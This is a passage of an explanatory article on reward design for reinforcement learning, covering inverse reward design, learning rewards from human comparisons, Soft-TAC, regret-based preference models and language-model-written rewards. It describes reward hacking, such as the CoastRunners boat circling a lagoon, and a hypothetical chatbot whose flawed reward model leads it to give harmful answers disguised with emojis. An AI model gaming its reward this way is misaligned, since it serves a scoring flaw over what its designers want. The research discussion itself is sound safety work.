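In other words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that is good by her true standards. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliable she is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

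$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before seeing Alice's reward, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. There is no lava on the training maps, so the lava total is 0 whatever she writes. The lava weight drops out of the fraction, so her reward doesn't change the robot's belief about it. The robot learns about grass and dirt but remains unsure about lava.

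Uncertainty about the lava weight doesn't by itself keep the robot off the lava. Suppose each move earns −1, a route across one lava cell takes 5 moves, and a detour takes 9. The lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

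A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first classified every cell as grass, dirt or target. For robots that took the reward literally, the problem was that the software could mistake lava for the target. Robots using inverse reward design had to infer the true reward from the classified terrain instead of the original numbers, which was harder.

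However, the robot would be too cautious, because it would also avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer about such cases. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan under many candidate rewards, and it works only if at least one candidate is close to the true reward.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer's reward leads to the behavior they want in the training environment. In Booth and colleagues' study, participant P25 wrote a reward for Hungry-Thirsty under which the best policy was to drink forever when food and water were far apart. If P25 had listed that layout as one they had considered, inverse reward design would have treated endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted. The 2017 experiments didn't test mistakes like this, because the researchers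 chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, so a change that helps in one can't spoil another. The method then looks for weights that explain all of these rewards together. With written weights $\tilde{\theta}_i$ for environment $\tilde{M}_i$, the belief about the true weights $\theta$ is

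$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i).$$

They tested it with 30 people on grid navigation and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Participants recruited online moved sliders until the robot followed a path shown to them. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. It also lowered regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, by 70% in new environments.

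Ratner and colleagues found that writing a separate reward for each environment had the clearest advantage over writing one joint reward when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. When every environment contained all of them, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one, and the two methods performed about equally. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants knew exactly what path they wanted, which a designer often doesn't.

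*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the reward from demonstrations instead of using a written one. In one example, the agent is unsure about the reward on one tile. Its average estimate is 8.0 for the shortcut through that tile and 5.2 for the detour, so it takes the shortcut. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7, and the agent takes the detour.

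Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies similar caution during training by giving less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's value differ, or when the people rating it disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the raters were simulated.

The method also assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty. This may be true in an unfamiliar situation, but it often isn't for a written rule. The game score that led the CoastRunners boat to circle a lagoon was exact, so several people reading it would not have disagreed.

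### Learning the reward from comparisons

If nobody can write a suitable reward, people can compare pairs of trajectories, or short segments of them, and an algorithm can fit a reward function to their choices. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp G(\tau_1)}{\exp G(\tau_1) + \exp G(\tau_2)}.$$

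If the returns are 10 and 8, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first trajectory. Training adjusts the reward to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses the first trajectory and 2.13 if they choose the second.

The model infers the difference in value between two outcomes from how consistently people choose one over the other. This works poorly for disasters. Nearly everyone prefers a parked car to a crash every time, so their choices don't show whether a crash should be valued at −50 or −990, and the designer still has to ask about lotteries.

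#### Soft-TAC

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures agreement between a reward's ranking and a person's, but it changes in jumps when two returns swap places. Gradient-based training needs a score that changes smoothly, so Muslimani and colleagues developed Soft-TAC in 2026:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_1$ and −1 if they prefer $\tau_2$, and the average is over all labelled pairs. The function tanh turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the transition steeper. Training minimises 1 minus this score. The next table compares the two losses for a single pair, with $\alpha = 1$.

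| Return of the preferred trajectory minus the other | Cross-entropy loss | Soft-TAC loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| −20 | 20.00 | 2.00 |

When the reward badly misranks a pair, cross-entropy still corrects it strongly, while the Soft-TAC loss is nearly flat, so the pair has almost no influence. Mostly ignoring the pair helps if the person clicked the wrong button, but it is a drawback if the reward wrongly scores a crash far above a safe trip.

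Muslimani and colleagues prove two results for the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. If every label is correct and some reward function of the chosen form can match them all, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that match every label. If some labels are wrong, the best solution stays the same as long as each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabelled.

In that limit, however, the loss becomes a step function, which has no useful gradient for training, so $\alpha$ has to be finite in practice. The guarantee also covers only the labelled comparisons.

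The experiments compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy in Lunar Lander, the simulated-robot tasks Reacher and Hopper, and the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Higher values are better except for lap times.

| Task and measure | Labelled pairs | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | About 9,900 per person | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
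| Hopper, return | About 5,700 per person | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 1,429 | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo 7, although it came close in Reacher (p = 0.055). In Reacher and Hopper, both learned rewards did far worse than the task's own reward, so the choice of loss mattered less than the difficulty of learning from these labels.

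In Lunar Lander, weights learned with Soft-TAC also did significantly better than weights practitioners tuned without the TAC, and about as well as weights tuned with it. This suggests that labelling can replace hand-tuning, at least when somebody has already chosen the features.

The lap-time experiment was easier because the faster lap always won the comparison, so the labels contained no human uncertainty. Training adjusted only the weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 because pairs that the reward couldn't rank correctly cancelled out the effect of the others. Those pairs had little effect on Soft-TAC, which produced a weight of 7.0.

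Training on another 118 pairs made the reward favour aggressive or timid driving. Agents trained with the aggressive Soft-TAC reward tried to overtake more often, collided more often and finished in better positions than those trained with the timid one. Compared with agents trained on the game's usual reward, the aggressive agents also collided more often, but they didn't try to overtake significantly more often or finish significantly higher.

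#### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A learned reward can also go wrong because people don't choose the way the model assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question the assumption that people compare short clips by the sum of the rewards in each.

Suppose every move earns −1, and two clips each show an agent starting four cells from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely prefer the one that moves towards the goal.

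Their alternative uses regret, which here means how far the agent's decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. Moving towards the goal has a regret of $-4 - (-2 - 2) = 0$, while moving away has a regret of $-4 - (-2 - 6) = 4$. With these values, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

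Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. On choices not used to fit the models, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person actually made was therefore about 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed-reward model. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

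The researchers then learned rewards from these choices. With about 180 or more choices, both models led to nearly optimal policies every time. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without that data.

The summed-reward model can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited data. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 to every reward raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But as in the earlier gridworld, that change can make an agent avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the right set of optimal policies.

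Regret has its own drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, but a novice watching a difficult task may not be able to. It also requires an estimate of the best achievable return under every reward considered during training, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

#### Optimising beyond the data

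A reward model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still produce a terrible policy. Lukas (2025) summarises a mathematical analysis of this problem, called error-regret mismatch, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

In their example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but the reward model's training data contains very few harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose such answers make up 1 in 10,000 training answers. A refusal is worth 0.9 and the harmful answer is worth 0, but the model scores the harmful answer at 1 and gets everything else right. Its average error is 0.0001. Yet a chatbot that maximises this reward will always give the harmful answer with emojis, and the true value of its answers to such questions will fall from 0.9 to 0.

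If the training data gives every action in every state some probability, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. But the rarer the rarest behaviour is, the smaller the error has to be, and in a realistic task it may have to be impossibly small. For any fixed error, there may be no safe way to distribute the data. If there are 1,000 harmful styles, for instance, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data, so a large mistake about that style barely affects the average error.

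Lukas reports similar results for training that includes a penalty for moving the policy far from its starting point, which developers usually include when training language models. These are worst-case results, so they show that a harmful reward model could pass the accuracy test, not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case.

One remedy is to train an agent, ask people to compare examples of its new behaviour, update the reward and repeat. This collects more data on the situations the agent actually reaches. But as *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* points out, it requires repeated training and new trajectories from the real environment, which may be expensive or unsafe to collect.

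### Having a language model write the reward

Language models can write reward functions with much less human work. The iterative systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares typically produce better rewards than people do. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats reward design as a tree search over candidate rewards and reports better performance and more efficient training than earlier systems.

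Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built a system that works from a written description of the task and doesn't need a success measure in advance. They found that the average candidate reward function fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of working, ten would give an 89% chance of at least one success, but someone or something would still have to identify which candidates worked.

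These results mostly concern task performance, which can be high while people still dislike the behaviour, as with the humanoid robots that scored well but moved unnaturally.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* comes closer to measuring agreement with preferences by comparing rewards learned from preference labels with rewards that a language model writes directly. The learned rewards were more aligned with the reference reward. However, the labels came from a known reward function or a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method captures what a person wants. There is therefore much stronger evidence that language models can write rewards with high task scores than that those rewards match people's preferences.

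A designer can check a model-written reward with the TAC, just like any other reward. This takes far less of the stakeholder's time than labelling thousands of comparisons. The table lists the main faults, a suitable remedy for each, and the human work each remedy requires.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost in human effort |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits outcomes or counts them twice | Rebuild it from objectives and a causal graph | Interviews with the stakeholder, and an expert's time to draw the graph |
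| The weights misstate trade-offs or acceptable risk | Narrow them with preference questions, including some about lotteries | About ten answers for one precise trade-off, and more for each added term |
| A shaping term changes which behaviour is best | Use potential-based shaping or remove the term | A little of the designer's time |
| The agent may meet conditions that the designer never considered | Use inverse reward design with cautious planning | A record of the conditions considered, and answers to any follow-up questions |
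| Fixing the reward for one environment spoils it for another | Write a separate reward for each and combine them | One tuning session per environment |
| Nobody can state the weights or features | Learn the reward from comparisons | 148 labelled pairs for eight weights in Lunar Lander, and thousands for the neural networks in Reacher and Hopper |
| A learned reward is wrong about behaviour missing from its data | Collect comparisons of the trained agent's behaviour and retrain | A new round of labelling after each round of training |
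| The reward ranks behaviour correctly but agents learn slowly from it | Have a language model propose shaping terms | Little writing, but someone must check the candidates and the trained agents |
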